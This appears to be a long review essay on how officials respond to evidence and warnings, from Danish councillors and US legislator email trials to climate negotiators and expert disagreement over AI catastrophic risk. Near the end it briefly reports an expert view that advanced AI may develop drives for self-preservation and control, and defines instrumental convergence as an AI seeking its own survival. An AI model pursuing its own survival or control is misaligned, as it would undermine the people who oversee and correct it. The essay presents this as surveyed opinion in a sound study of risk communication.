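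Christensen and Moynihan tried to correct the bias by telling people that they would have to justify their answers, which had made ordinary people reason more carefully in earlier research. Their main experiment recruited 889 councillors from the same 2,445 in the last two months of 2014, so many of the same people probably took part in both studies. The councillors read a table comparing two providers of care for the elderly. They had a 92 per cent chance of finding the right answer when it fully suited their views, but only 57 per cent, barely better than guessing, when it fully contradicted them. Their attitudes made no such difference when the providers were called A and B, so weak arithmetic cannot explain the gap.

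Having to justify an answer made both councillors and members of the public put more effort into processing the information. It weakened the influence of prior attitudes among the public but strengthened it among councillors, who then relied less on the evidence. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians may have more reason to stay consistent, because other people watch them and punish them for abandoning a commitment.

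Politicians can also accept a figure and decide that it does not matter, which better tables would not prevent. In related research, left-leaning Danish politicians generally ranked academic results below pupils' well-being, but reversed the order when they saw evidence that public schools did better academically.

### Helping officials read results

Readers with no position to defend may benefit more from a change in presentation. Vivalt and Coville's participants put more weight on new information when they saw the range containing the middle half of the results as well as an estimate and its confidence interval. But that test was about temperatures, and the extra weight is an improvement only if people were giving the information too little before.

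The same researchers ran a separate experiment with 877 online workers rather than officials. The workers bid tokens for study results of varying precision. When they saw confidence intervals, they bid 22 tokens for the most precise study and 17 for the least. When they saw the equivalent sample sizes instead, they bid 26 and 15. Someone following Bayes' rule would have bid 40 and 5, so showing sample sizes reduced the workers' neglect of precision, but most of it remained. They also bid more for a 99 per cent interval than for a 95 per cent interval that carried the same information, which suggests that many did not understand what a confidence interval is.

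Vivalt and Coville report that other researchers have had some success with group discussion, statistics training, pooled findings from several studies, and decision aids. Nellis (2018) examined pooled findings in an experiment with policy practitioners, and Toma and Bell designed decision aids to make US federal officials more sensitive to the size of a programme's impact.

Which studies officials trust depends on more than presentation. Nakajima (2021) asked officials in American state and local education agencies to choose between studies. They preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies, even though many researchers consider observational studies weaker. The Brazilian mayors, by contrast, showed little preference about location on average. An organisation may therefore persuade officials more by choosing a setting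 familiar to them than by paying for a more rigorous design.

### What carries over to warnings about AI

The nutrition trial is the best argument for sending officials briefs about AI catastrophic risk. In the trial, readers who started without an opinion ended up with views closest to the evidence. Many officials probably have no settled view on AI catastrophic risk, because few had reason to consider it before 2023. If the same is true of AI, a plain brief sent early may achieve more than an excellent one sent after ministers and party leaders have taken sides.

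But an official with no view on AI catastrophe may still have views that affect how they read about it. The Danish councillors' opinions on privatisation affected how they read the table, even though the researchers had invented the schools in it. An official who has never thought about losing control of an AI system may have firm views on regulation, technology companies or competition with China, and a brief that calls for mandatory safety tests touches on all three. Advocates could leave the recommendation out, but then the brief would give a persuaded official nothing to act on. In the nutrition trial, adding an opinion piece did no harm to readers' beliefs and made them keener to pass the message on, though farming projects are a much less partisan subject than regulating an industry.

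Warnings about AI risk are at a disadvantage because they tell officials that a danger is larger than they thought, and participants in Vivalt and Coville's study changed their beliefs less after bad news than after good news. The comparison is loose, because the bad news in that study was that a programme worked less well than participants had hoped. It fits best for a minister who is counting on AI for economic growth and reads that the technology may be unsafe. Advocates could try to turn the message into good news by leading with a policy that works, but they have no measured effect to cite.

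Wide error bars affect beliefs and decisions differently. An official who neglects precision will give a vague warning more weight than it deserves, which helps the advocate but misinforms the official. But when participants had to commit money, they moved it away from the programme with uncertain results and towards further research. An official who learns that experts disagree widely about AI risk may likewise accept that the risk is real and fund a study of it. Because a study takes time, wide error bars weaken any brief that asks for immediate action.

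A confidence interval narrows as a study grows, but asking another hundred AI experts does not reveal which of their theories is right. Replacing intervals with sample sizes helped the online workers, but it would not help an official faced with this kind of disagreement.

Advocates who meet scepticism tend to send more evidence and press politicians to explain themselves in public. The Danish results suggest that both could harden the opinions of politicians who have already chosen a side. A short private briefing, before a legislator has said anything on the subject, would avoid this, but people who think the warning is exaggerated would not be there to challenge it.

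Caveats in briefs also need more care than they usually get. Some readers in the nutrition trial turned "promising" into "proven". Readers could just as easily turn a report that testers cannot rule out a dangerous capability into a claim that the model has it, and an official who repeats that claim will be embarrassed when somebody checks. An advocate can guard against this by asking a few officials to describe the message in their own words before sending the brief more widely.

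The researchers in these experiments did not ask anyone to judge the probability of an unprecedented disaster, check whether changed beliefs affected votes, or compare a warning from a campaign group with the same warning from a neutral body. That last comparison would be easy to make. Researchers could randomly send legislators a brief on AI risk from a national science academy, the same text from a campaign group, or a brief on something else. They could ask for estimates of the risk immediately and six months later, then count the questions each legislator put to ministers.

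If a third of the 650 members of the British House of Commons took part, such a trial would have only about 217 people across its three groups. Beynon and colleagues calculated that 200 participants in two groups are enough to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Researchers would therefore probably miss an effect as small as most in this literature unless they recruited from several parliaments.

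## Emails and expert briefings tried on US legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. The emails concerned AI policy in general rather than catastrophe. The experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), tested whether a story would interest legislators as much as expert information when governments were already asking for more expertise on the subject.

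### Six versions of one email

Each email invited the recipient to a webinar for state legislators that the team held that December. The team randomly sent each office one of six versions, which combined three kinds of content with two themes. The content was a story, expert information with fact sheets, or, for a control group, only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. The theme was either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. Schiff and Schiff describe two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

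An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories worked as well as expert information.

Both increases are relative to the control group, so their size in percentage points depends on what share of offices engaged with the control email. A similar mailing gives a rough idea of that share. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators in March 2021 about child abuse and other childhood trauma, and 3.2 per cent clicked the link to a policy brief. If the control rate in the AI experiment was about the same, expert information added 0.9 percentage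 points and stories added 1.1. Sending the story to every state legislator in the country would then have led about 80 more offices to engage than sending the control email. Even if the control rate was 10 per cent, the gains would be only 2.8 and 3.4 points.

The control email also gave legislators little reason to click, because it linked to an organisation's website rather than to anything about AI policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an email with some substance attracts more interest than an introduction without any, but weaker evidence that stories attract more interest than other content, since fact sheets did about as well.

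Legislators in both parties engaged as much with material on AI's ethical problems as with material on economic competition. Engagement varied more with the type of legislature. Some American legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have full-time staff, and legislators in the better-resourced ones engaged much more. So did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff did not randomise either of these characteristics, so other differences between states may explain these gaps in engagement. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to inform legislators cheaply, because the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need outside information most, and their members are the least likely to open it.

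A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an assistant, was curious. Schiff and Schiff did not measure whether anyone's beliefs or votes changed. All the emails came from the same think tank, so the experiment, like the Brazilian one, leaves open whether another sender would have done better. The emails also went out about a year before ChatGPT's release, when a message about AI was more of a novelty for legislators than it is now.

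The subject of the story matters too. Williams really was arrested, and a legislator could easily imagine the same thing happening to a constituent. Nobody can tell a true story about an AI catastrophe, so an advocate has to either describe a smaller incident and argue that it points to something worse, or invent a scenario. The experiment tested neither approach.

### Whose story, and which numbers

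*Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials in which researchers at Penn State University tested stories in emails about substance use. In each trial they sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails with fact sheets to federal and state policymakers whom they had identified as champions of the issue. In the first two trials, policymakers clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the email included a story about the sender's own experience of substance use or reasons for studying it than when it had no story. In later trials the sender told someone else's story, and policymakers opened the email, replied to it and clicked on the fact sheet less often. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, suggested that policymakers may find such stories inauthentic.

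The story of Robert Williams was also borrowed, but it helped in the AI experiment. The comparison emails may partly explain the difference. The Penn State team compared a story plus a fact sheet with the same fact sheet alone, whereas Schiff and Schiff's control email had no substantive content. A borrowed story may work better than an email without substance but no better than plain information. The Penn State recipients were also already committed to the issue, and Brennen gives no figures for the size of the effects.

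In another experiment, personal stories may have lowered attendance at a briefing. Researchers in Canada's Northwest Territories invited policymakers to hear how policies affect men and women differently, and included personal stories in some of the invitations. *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* reports that people whose invitation had no story were more likely to attend. This is weak evidence that stories put people off, because severe floods in several communities kept some elected officials away, and these officials may have been unevenly divided between the groups. But the researchers had registered their hypothesis in advance, and they noted that few of the earlier studies favouring stories had done so.

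The Penn State trials suggest that an AI safety researcher writing to a legislator should explain why they went into the field rather than retell somebody else's warning. This is easy to try, though nobody has tested it with emails about AI.

Purtle and colleagues divided the 50 states into three groups and emailed their legislators statistics on childhood trauma instead of stories. The first group received national figures, the second received figures for their own state, and the third received their state's figures with an estimate of what child abuse costs its public services. The researchers counted an email as opened when it loaded an invisible one-pixel image, and they also tracked clicks on a one-page policy brief.

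Including costs raised opening rates, but only among Democrats. In the first of two emails, 28.4 per cent of Democrats opened the version with costs and 19.3 per cent opened the version with national figures. Among Republicans the rates were 17.4 and 17.8 per cent, and only 11.3 per cent opened the version with state figures and no costs. In a 2017 survey, however, legislators had rated local data and economic evidence as extremely important, and Republicans were especially likely to do so. Officials' stated preferences are evidently a poor guide to which emails they open.

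The versions of the email did not differ significantly in how many legislators clicked through to the brief, and only 16 legislators asked for a consultation after the first email. Purtle and colleagues think the words "economic impact" in the subject line produced the extra openings. Legislators would have read the subject line before seeing any of the evidence.

Even the effect on opening rates is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each group so that legislators would not pass different versions to each other. This left only about 17 states in each group, and legislators within a state behaved alike, perhaps partly because they shared an email system. By a rough calculation, this made the 6,509 legislators about as informative as a few hundred independent ones. When the researchers allowed for this similarity, they estimated that the version with costs raised the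 odds of opening by 21 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a 45 per cent decrease to a 166 per cent increase. The partisan difference is uncertain too, because it comes from an analysis that treated legislators in the same state as independent.

It is still plausible, because the two parties already draw on different research. An analysis of 25 years of policy documents, reported by The Journalist's Resource, showed very little overlap between the scientific studies cited by Democratic and Republican sources in congressional committees and think tanks.

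Researchers often measure opens and clicks because they can record them without asking busy people to fill in a survey, but some studies have looked at other outcomes. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments to study how staff briefings, cues from other legislators and group deliberation affect legislators' positions on policies. A trial in the US Congress also looked at the bills that offices introduced.

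### Researchers matched with congressional offices

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration is a knowledge-brokering programme that Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and others run from Penn State. It starts with what a legislator's office wants to know, unlike email campaigns, which start with what the sender wants to say. In *Federal use of research evidence*, Green, Crowley and Scott divide the work into three parts. Staff find out which policy questions an office needs evidence on, prepare a network of researchers to answer quickly, and then help offices and researchers keep working together.

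If an office is working on the opioid crisis, for example, the programme's staff look for researchers who study substance use, set up a meeting and make sure somebody follows up. The researchers answer the office's specific questions, and Penn State emphasises that they do not lobby. In Pielke's terms, the programme tries to act as an honest broker, although the office decides which issue to discuss.

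In a pilot, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for things such as briefs, speakers and policy analysis, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. This shows that offices would use the service, but not what they would have done without it.

The team then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021). They randomly assigned some congressional offices to receive researchers' support on child and family policy, and compared them with offices that did not. They also randomised the researchers, to study how taking part affected them.

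Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* reports that, compared with other offices in the study, legislators with researchers' support introduced 23 per cent more bills that referred to research evidence. Their staff also placed more value on using research to understand problems. To measure how lawmakers use research, Long, Green and colleagues, in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, developed a questionnaire, which they gave to 80 congressional staff, and a way of coding the text of bills.

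This is the strongest causal evidence that brokers change what legislators do. Most earlier claims about brokers came from interviews and case studies, where a collaboration may have succeeded because the office was already keen. The evidence here is also better than that from the email trials, because introducing a bill takes more effort than clicking a link, and researchers can check bills in the public record.

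But a bill that refers to research may not follow what the research found. An office that has met a helpful researcher could add a supporting citation to a bill it had already planned, which would be symbolic use. Staff members' answers suggest that the programme also encouraged conceptual use, since they came to value research for understanding problems. These answers are less reliable than the bills, because staff knew whether a researcher had helped them, and those who had been helped may have answered politely.

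What counts as a reference to research also matters. In their article *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), Crowley and Scott (2023) searched federal bills for research terms. Some of the keywords in their charts refer to findings or "evidence-based" practice, but others refer to collecting data or conducting studies. On a count like this, a bill that orders a new study would count the same as a bill that applies an existing one. Ordering a study is sometimes the right response to uncertainty, but it can also be a way to put off a decision.

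Crowley and Scott point out that, over 30 years, federal bills on behavioural health that mentioned scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to pass as those that did not. They found similar patterns for substance abuse, human trafficking and state legislation. However, nobody randomised which bills mentioned evidence. Experienced sponsors with more staff may be better both at citing research and at getting bills passed, and longer bills have more room for research terms. The two results together therefore don't show that matching an office with a researcher makes its bills more likely to pass. The trial showed an effect on the bills that offices introduced, and Congress passes only a small share of those.

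Two other features limit what advocates can learn from the trial. It tested a package of meetings, quick answers, follow-up and a non-lobbying host, so we can't tell which parts produced the effect. The people who designed the programme also ran the trial, and they know its methods better than anyone who copies it will. Public health researchers in Texas have since adapted the programme for their state legislature, and *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* describes how they first trained researchers to work with legislators. It would be useful to know whether the effect holds when a different team runs the programme.

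The difference in subject is a more serious difficulty for work on AI catastrophic risk. Many offices have long been concerned with child and family policy, and many university researchers can describe programmes in that field that others have already evaluated. A broker on AI would have fewer independent experts to call on and would often have to answer that experts disagree. Offices are also more likely to ask about AI and jobs, or chatbots and children, than about losing control of a future system. A broker who follows the Penn State method would answer those questions and raise catastrophe only where it was relevant. An organisation that believes time is short may not have the patience for this.

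An advocate could instead choose the topic and ask for a particular law, as people do in many private briefings, including some in Congress in 2026. This may work, but the trial is not evidence that it does. Think tanks often answer officials' questions in one meeting and promote their own proposals in the next. The Penn State results apply to the first kind of meeting.

### What local officials thought before and after ChatGPT

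How much a briefing can achieve depends partly on what officials already think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in counties, towns and cities, one with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and one with 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Share agreeing that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
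|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Officials also became more pessimistic about the effects of AI up to 2100. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who expected the overall effect to be positive fell from 37 to 22 per cent, and the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

Support for regulation rose by 18 points in about a year, and by 25 points among Republicans. Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other influences, but they think further sudden advances in AI would probably raise support again. In Kingdon's terms, a popular product did more for the problem stream than any known message has. An email that persuades one more office in a hundred to click seems minor by comparison, although clicks and opinions about regulation are not directly comparable.

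The rise could also easily mislead advocates about their own influence. If a group had surveyed and briefed a hundred of these officials in the autumn of 2022 and surveyed them again the following spring, it would have found about 18 more supporting regulation even if the briefing had no effect, and it would probably have credited the briefing.

Most local officials worried about harms more immediate than catastrophe. Majorities expected more surveillance (83 per cent), misinformation (69 per cent) and political polarisation (59 per cent). When Hatz and colleagues asked about the probability of a war between great powers, 24 per cent said they did not know. Still, 72 per cent supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. That wording is so broad that someone thinking of a biased hiring tool and someone thinking of a rogue system could both agree.

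Of the officials, 52 per cent said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 per cent said they did. The nutrition brief worked best with people like the first group, who had yet to form a firm view. But 57 per cent of officials thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, so many had no pressing reason to read a brief.

### How agreement on AI turned partisan

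Democrats and Republicans in these surveys largely agreed about what AI would do, but disagreed more about what government should do about it. State legislators showed the same pattern. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports an online survey of the legislators from the 2021 email experiment, to which 129 offices in 44 states responded. Only about 2 per cent of those invited replied, and Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so the results for each party are imprecise.

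Democratic and Republican legislators held similar views on the problem but differed on the remedy. About 65 per cent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similarly, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the statement that these risks would not be too difficult to address. But two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI.

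To see how this worked in practice, Jacobson and colleagues traced five votes on AI laws in three states.

| Law | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Public access to documents about the software, with no exception for trade secrets | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI review of video interviews for jobs | Employers must notify applicants and obtain their consent | Support from both parties |
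| Illinois, 2021: amendment on hiring | Employers that rely only on AI to choose whom to interview must report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Insurers must test their systems and report the results | Party-line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and public schools, and a working group | Support from both parties |

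In Idaho, supporters at first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Opponents saw the bill as a "solution in search of a problem", as a lawyer for the defence association put it. The sponsor then dropped the requirement and argued only that the public should be able to see how the software worked. No one voted against the amended bill. In Illinois and in the Colorado insurance debate, the argument moved towards racial discrimination, an issue on which the parties already had fixed positions, and Republican opposition grew.

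Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a law on AI attracts support from both parties when its supporters present the problem as new, and loses one party's support when they tie it to an old dispute. Advocates can use this by choosing which policy area to place an AI issue in, which the researchers call subsystem shopping. But a bill with a vaguely defined problem and a mild remedy can win a vote without achieving much. One Democrat in Illinois warned that merely notifying applicants would give employers cover to use biased systems. The researchers chose only laws that passed, so they cannot say how often the same tactics failed.

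The witnesses may have mattered too. Ten insurance associations opposed the Colorado insurance bill or asked for changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. The next year, six academics testified on a facial recognition bill, all in favour of restricting the technology, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the bills affected different industries. The industry witnesses on facial recognition were developers of the technology being regulated, whereas those on insurance were businesses that used the technology being regulated, and insurers have agents in every district. In the survey, legislators of both parties ranked academics second among seven sources to listen to on AI's ethical and social implications, and third on security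 and economic competition. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

For AI catastrophic risk, this evidence points to the same difficulty as the Danish experiments, but at the stage when a bill is being written. Loss of control over an AI system was a new problem that neither party had claimed, and academics were prominent among the people warning of it, which made legislators more likely to listen. But legislators who agree that the danger is real may still divide over a remedy such as licences or a new regulator. Jacobson and colleagues think the period in which both parties could easily cooperate on AI has been closing since 2022, as lobbying has become better organised and the proposals more demanding.

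## Climate negotiators shown uncertain forecasts

An official who takes a warning seriously still has to decide how much to trust the forecast behind it. Climate policy is a good place to study that decision, because scientists publish detailed forecasts of a danger that lies mostly in the future, and researchers have tested climate negotiators. The tests took place at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, where governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C.

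### What officials did with thirty climate models

In *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the conference. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

The interviewers asked participants to assume that every country would carry out its pledges on emissions. Participants gave the probability that by 2100 the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C, or more than 4°C. The median participant gave only an 8 per cent chance to warming below 2°C, the conference's goal. Representatives of emerging economies and of countries vulnerable to climate change were more pessimistic than those from rich countries.

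The interviewers next showed participants a chart of 30 climate models' predictions, assuming global emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030. They asked for the four probabilities again, on that assumption and "based on the projections we have just shown you". About 19 per cent of participants gave answers that matched the models' forecast almost exactly, and 61 per cent moved their answers towards it. 18 per cent did not change any of their four answers.

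On average, people's final answers stayed closer to their own first estimates than to the forecast. On a measure where zero means two sets of probabilities are identical, participants started at an average distance of 0.41 from the forecast and ended at 0.32, closing about a fifth of the gap. Because nearly a fifth of them had adopted the forecast, the others probably ended up little closer to it on average. By comparison, the Brazilian officials gave their first study result a weight of 0.37, though the two measures are only loosely comparable.

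The following May, the researchers put the same questions to business students acting as national delegates in a simulated climate negotiation. The article gives their number as 140 in one place and 113 in another. The students' first estimates were similar to the policymakers', but 25 per cent of the students adopted the forecast almost exactly, and as a group they ended up nearer to it than the policymakers did.

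Bosetti and colleagues discuss several reasons why the policymakers moved less than the students. The policymakers were more confident in their first estimates, with a median of 5 out of 7 compared with the students' 4. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the most confident finished furthest from the forecast. Negotiators finished further from it on average than other policymakers, but the two groups did not differ among people who were confident in their first estimates. Negotiators may have been wary of contradicting their country's position, a concern that students playing delegates would not have had.

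Some participants may also have answered a different question. The interviewers asked them to assume constant emissions, but people who knew the negotiations well may have doubted that emissions would stay constant and allowed for this in their answers. The preprint raises this possibility, and says that otherwise anyone who was not a climate scientist and had no private information about the models should rationally have adopted the forecast. But the published article accepts that people aware of controversies over the forecast could reasonably give more weight to their own views.

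The task was also hard. Only 18 per cent of participants gave four probabilities that added up to 100. Doctors, lawyers and options traders have made the same mistake in other studies. The researchers rescaled the answers that did not add up, but the main findings did not depend on this. Still, officials who make this mistake may not get much from a chart of probabilities.

### Showing every model

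Each participant saw one of three versions of the chart, chosen at random. All three had a box covering the middle 90 per cent of the models' predictions, with a line at the average. One version had nothing else, another added a dot for each prediction outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to move towards the forecast in all the temperature ranges except the one above 4°C. The improvement did not show up on other measures, such as the overall distance from the forecast, so the result is promising but not established. The chart's format made no significant difference to the students. Bosetti and colleagues conclude that anyone designing such a chart should test it on the people who will use it.

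Participants also rated how credible the information was. The average ratings were 4.6 out of 7 for the plain box, 4.5 with the outlying models and 4.8 with every model, and the differences could easily be due to chance. So showing officials how the models disagreed did not seem to make the forecast less credible to them. But even the plain box showed a range, so the experiment did not test whether a speaker would lose trust by replacing "3°C" with "between 2 and 4°C". The forecasts also came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which most people at a climate conference already knew. A campaigner whom an official has never met has less of a reputation to draw on, and Cash and colleagues' warning that opponents exploit admitted uncertainty still applies.

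An advocate could copy the most successful chart by plotting each AI expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe as a dot instead of quoting an average. But these dots would run from almost zero to almost 100 per cent, whereas most of the climate models' dots sat inside one box. An official might reasonably conclude that nobody knows how likely catastrophe is.

### Betting on unknown odds

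Economists use "ambiguity" to mean that people lack the information to put a probability on an outcome. Cairney and Oliver use the word differently. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested for it at the Paris conference with 80 people from 49 countries. They used "policymaker" broadly, since 43 of the 80 were negotiators and most of the others represented campaign groups or universities.

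Participants chose a colour and bet that a ball drawn from an urn would match it. A correct bet paid €50, and one participant in every 50 played for real money. One urn held 50 red balls and 50 black. Participants compared it with each of three other urns, and each time could pick either urn or say they did not mind.

| The other urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Did not mind | Preferred the other urn |
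|---|---|---|---|
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| Two experts disagree: one says all red, the other all black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| A coin toss decides between all red and all black | 24 | 41 | 15 |

Someone with no reason to favour either colour should expect to win half the time from any of these urns. Yet 57.5 per cent of the policymakers avoided the urn with the unknown mix, and about half avoided the urn on which the experts disagreed. Among 189 university students who did the same tasks, 70 per cent avoided the unknown mix.

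The coin-toss urn tested whether people simply could not work out the odds. Of the 46 policymakers who avoided the unknown mix, 22 were indifferent between the coin toss and the 50–50 urn. These 22 could handle two-stage odds and still disliked unknown odds. Berger and Bosetti conclude that ambiguity aversion is not necessarily a mistake, though philosophers and economists still argue about whether it is rational.

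The urn with two experts comes closest to the situation of a minister who hears Hinton and LeCun disagree about AI. But the experts were imaginary and absolutely certain, and betting for €50 is very different from making a law. Even if ministers do feel the same aversion to ambiguity, it could lead them to regulate AI more or less strictly. In models of climate policy, ambiguity aversion favours stricter limits, because cutting emissions keeps the planet closer to conditions people already know. A minister who sees advanced AI as the more uncertain option might want to slow it down, but one who worries about falling behind other countries might see regulation as more uncertain. A third response is to fund more research, as Vivalt and Coville's participants did when they saw wide error bars.

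### Choosing without an agreed probability

The textbook way to decide under risk is to multiply each possible loss by its probability, add the results and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Millner, Dietz and Heal point out in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* that we may not know enough about the effects of climate change to justify such probabilities, in which case the textbook method may be the wrong standard of rationality.

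Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed an alternative known as decision making under deep uncertainty. The analyst lists the available options and a wide range of scenarios, including pessimistic ones, and works out how each option would do in each scenario, without asking experts to agree on a forecast. This shows where an option fails badly, so the analyst can try to improve it. The aim is to find an option that does tolerably well in most scenarios, rather than the one that does best in a single forecast. The government may also start with a modest step and specify in advance what new information would lead it to do more or less.

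One simple way to compare options is by regret, which is how much more an option costs in a scenario than the best option would have. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and halves the chance of a loss of 100. Experts put that chance at 0.1 to 10 per cent, with a middle estimate of 1 per cent.

| Chance of the loss | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
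| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 0.95 for buying |
| 1% | 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 for buying |
| 10% | 10 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 for not buying |

At the middle estimate the safeguard saves 0.5 and costs 1, so someone maximising expected value would not buy it. But the largest possible regret is 0.95 from buying it and 4 from not buying it, so someone minimising their largest regret would buy it.

Much of the difference comes from using the middle estimate. If an official gives the three estimates equal weight, the average chance is 3.7 per cent, the safeguard saves 1.85, and expected value also favours buying it. A few high estimates raise an average a lot, and people disagree about whether they should. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, that means are misleading when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and gives a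 best estimate of about 1.6 per cent. However, an official who decides by expected value and gives the 10 per cent estimate some weight cannot then ignore it.

Minimising regret depends even more on extreme estimates. If the most worried expert had said 3 per cent instead of 10, the largest regret from not buying would have been only 0.5, and the rule would have favoured not buying. An advocate who can choose the experts can therefore determine the result. Lempert's approach is less vulnerable to this, because the analyst reports the point at which the decision changes instead of applying one rule. In the example that point is a chance of 2 per cent, where the safeguard's expected savings equal its cost. The experts need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 2 per cent.

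The approach often favours moderate measures. Suppose a stricter safeguard would cost 4 and remove the risk entirely. It would be the best choice if the risk were 10 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent it would cost 3.9 more than the best option. Doing nothing could cost up to 6 more than the best option, and the original safeguard at most 2 more. The original safeguard therefore has the smallest maximum regret.

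These figures all assume that the safeguard works. If some experts think it would instead raise a 10 per cent chance to 15 per cent, the expected cost of buying it in that scenario is 16, against 10 for doing nothing. The largest regret is then 6 from buying and 4 from not buying, so under the rule the better choice is not to buy. This matters for AI because opponents of regulation often argue that it would make the world less safe.

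### Why experts disagree about AI catastrophe

People who work on AI safety often ask each other for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, by LeCun, to 99 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Estimates of extinction risk differ widely even in a careful exercise. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent several months estimating the risk and trying to persuade each other. Some were AI experts, and others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting events such as elections and wars.

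| Estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The tournament is four years old and AI has advanced enormously since, so people might well give different numbers today. The finding more likely to still hold is that few participants changed their minds, although they were paid to persuade each other. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

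Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off if they misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

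The experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried. 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term, which refers to the idea that an AI pursuing almost any goal would tend to seek things like its own survival. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it may just as well be that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Only about 10 per cent of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship. Field also asked participants to read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their beliefs. The experts seem to have held on to their first views much as the Paris negotiators did.

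### Should such numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not rely on these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none works for existential risk from AI.

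A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. But nothing resembles the creation of a superintelligent AI closely enough, and the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution are poor guides to whether people would lose control of one. Another method is to reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the chance of a huge one that nobody has observed. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will handle AI. Without either similar events or a reliable theory, a forecaster relies on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the result as a guess presented as a number.

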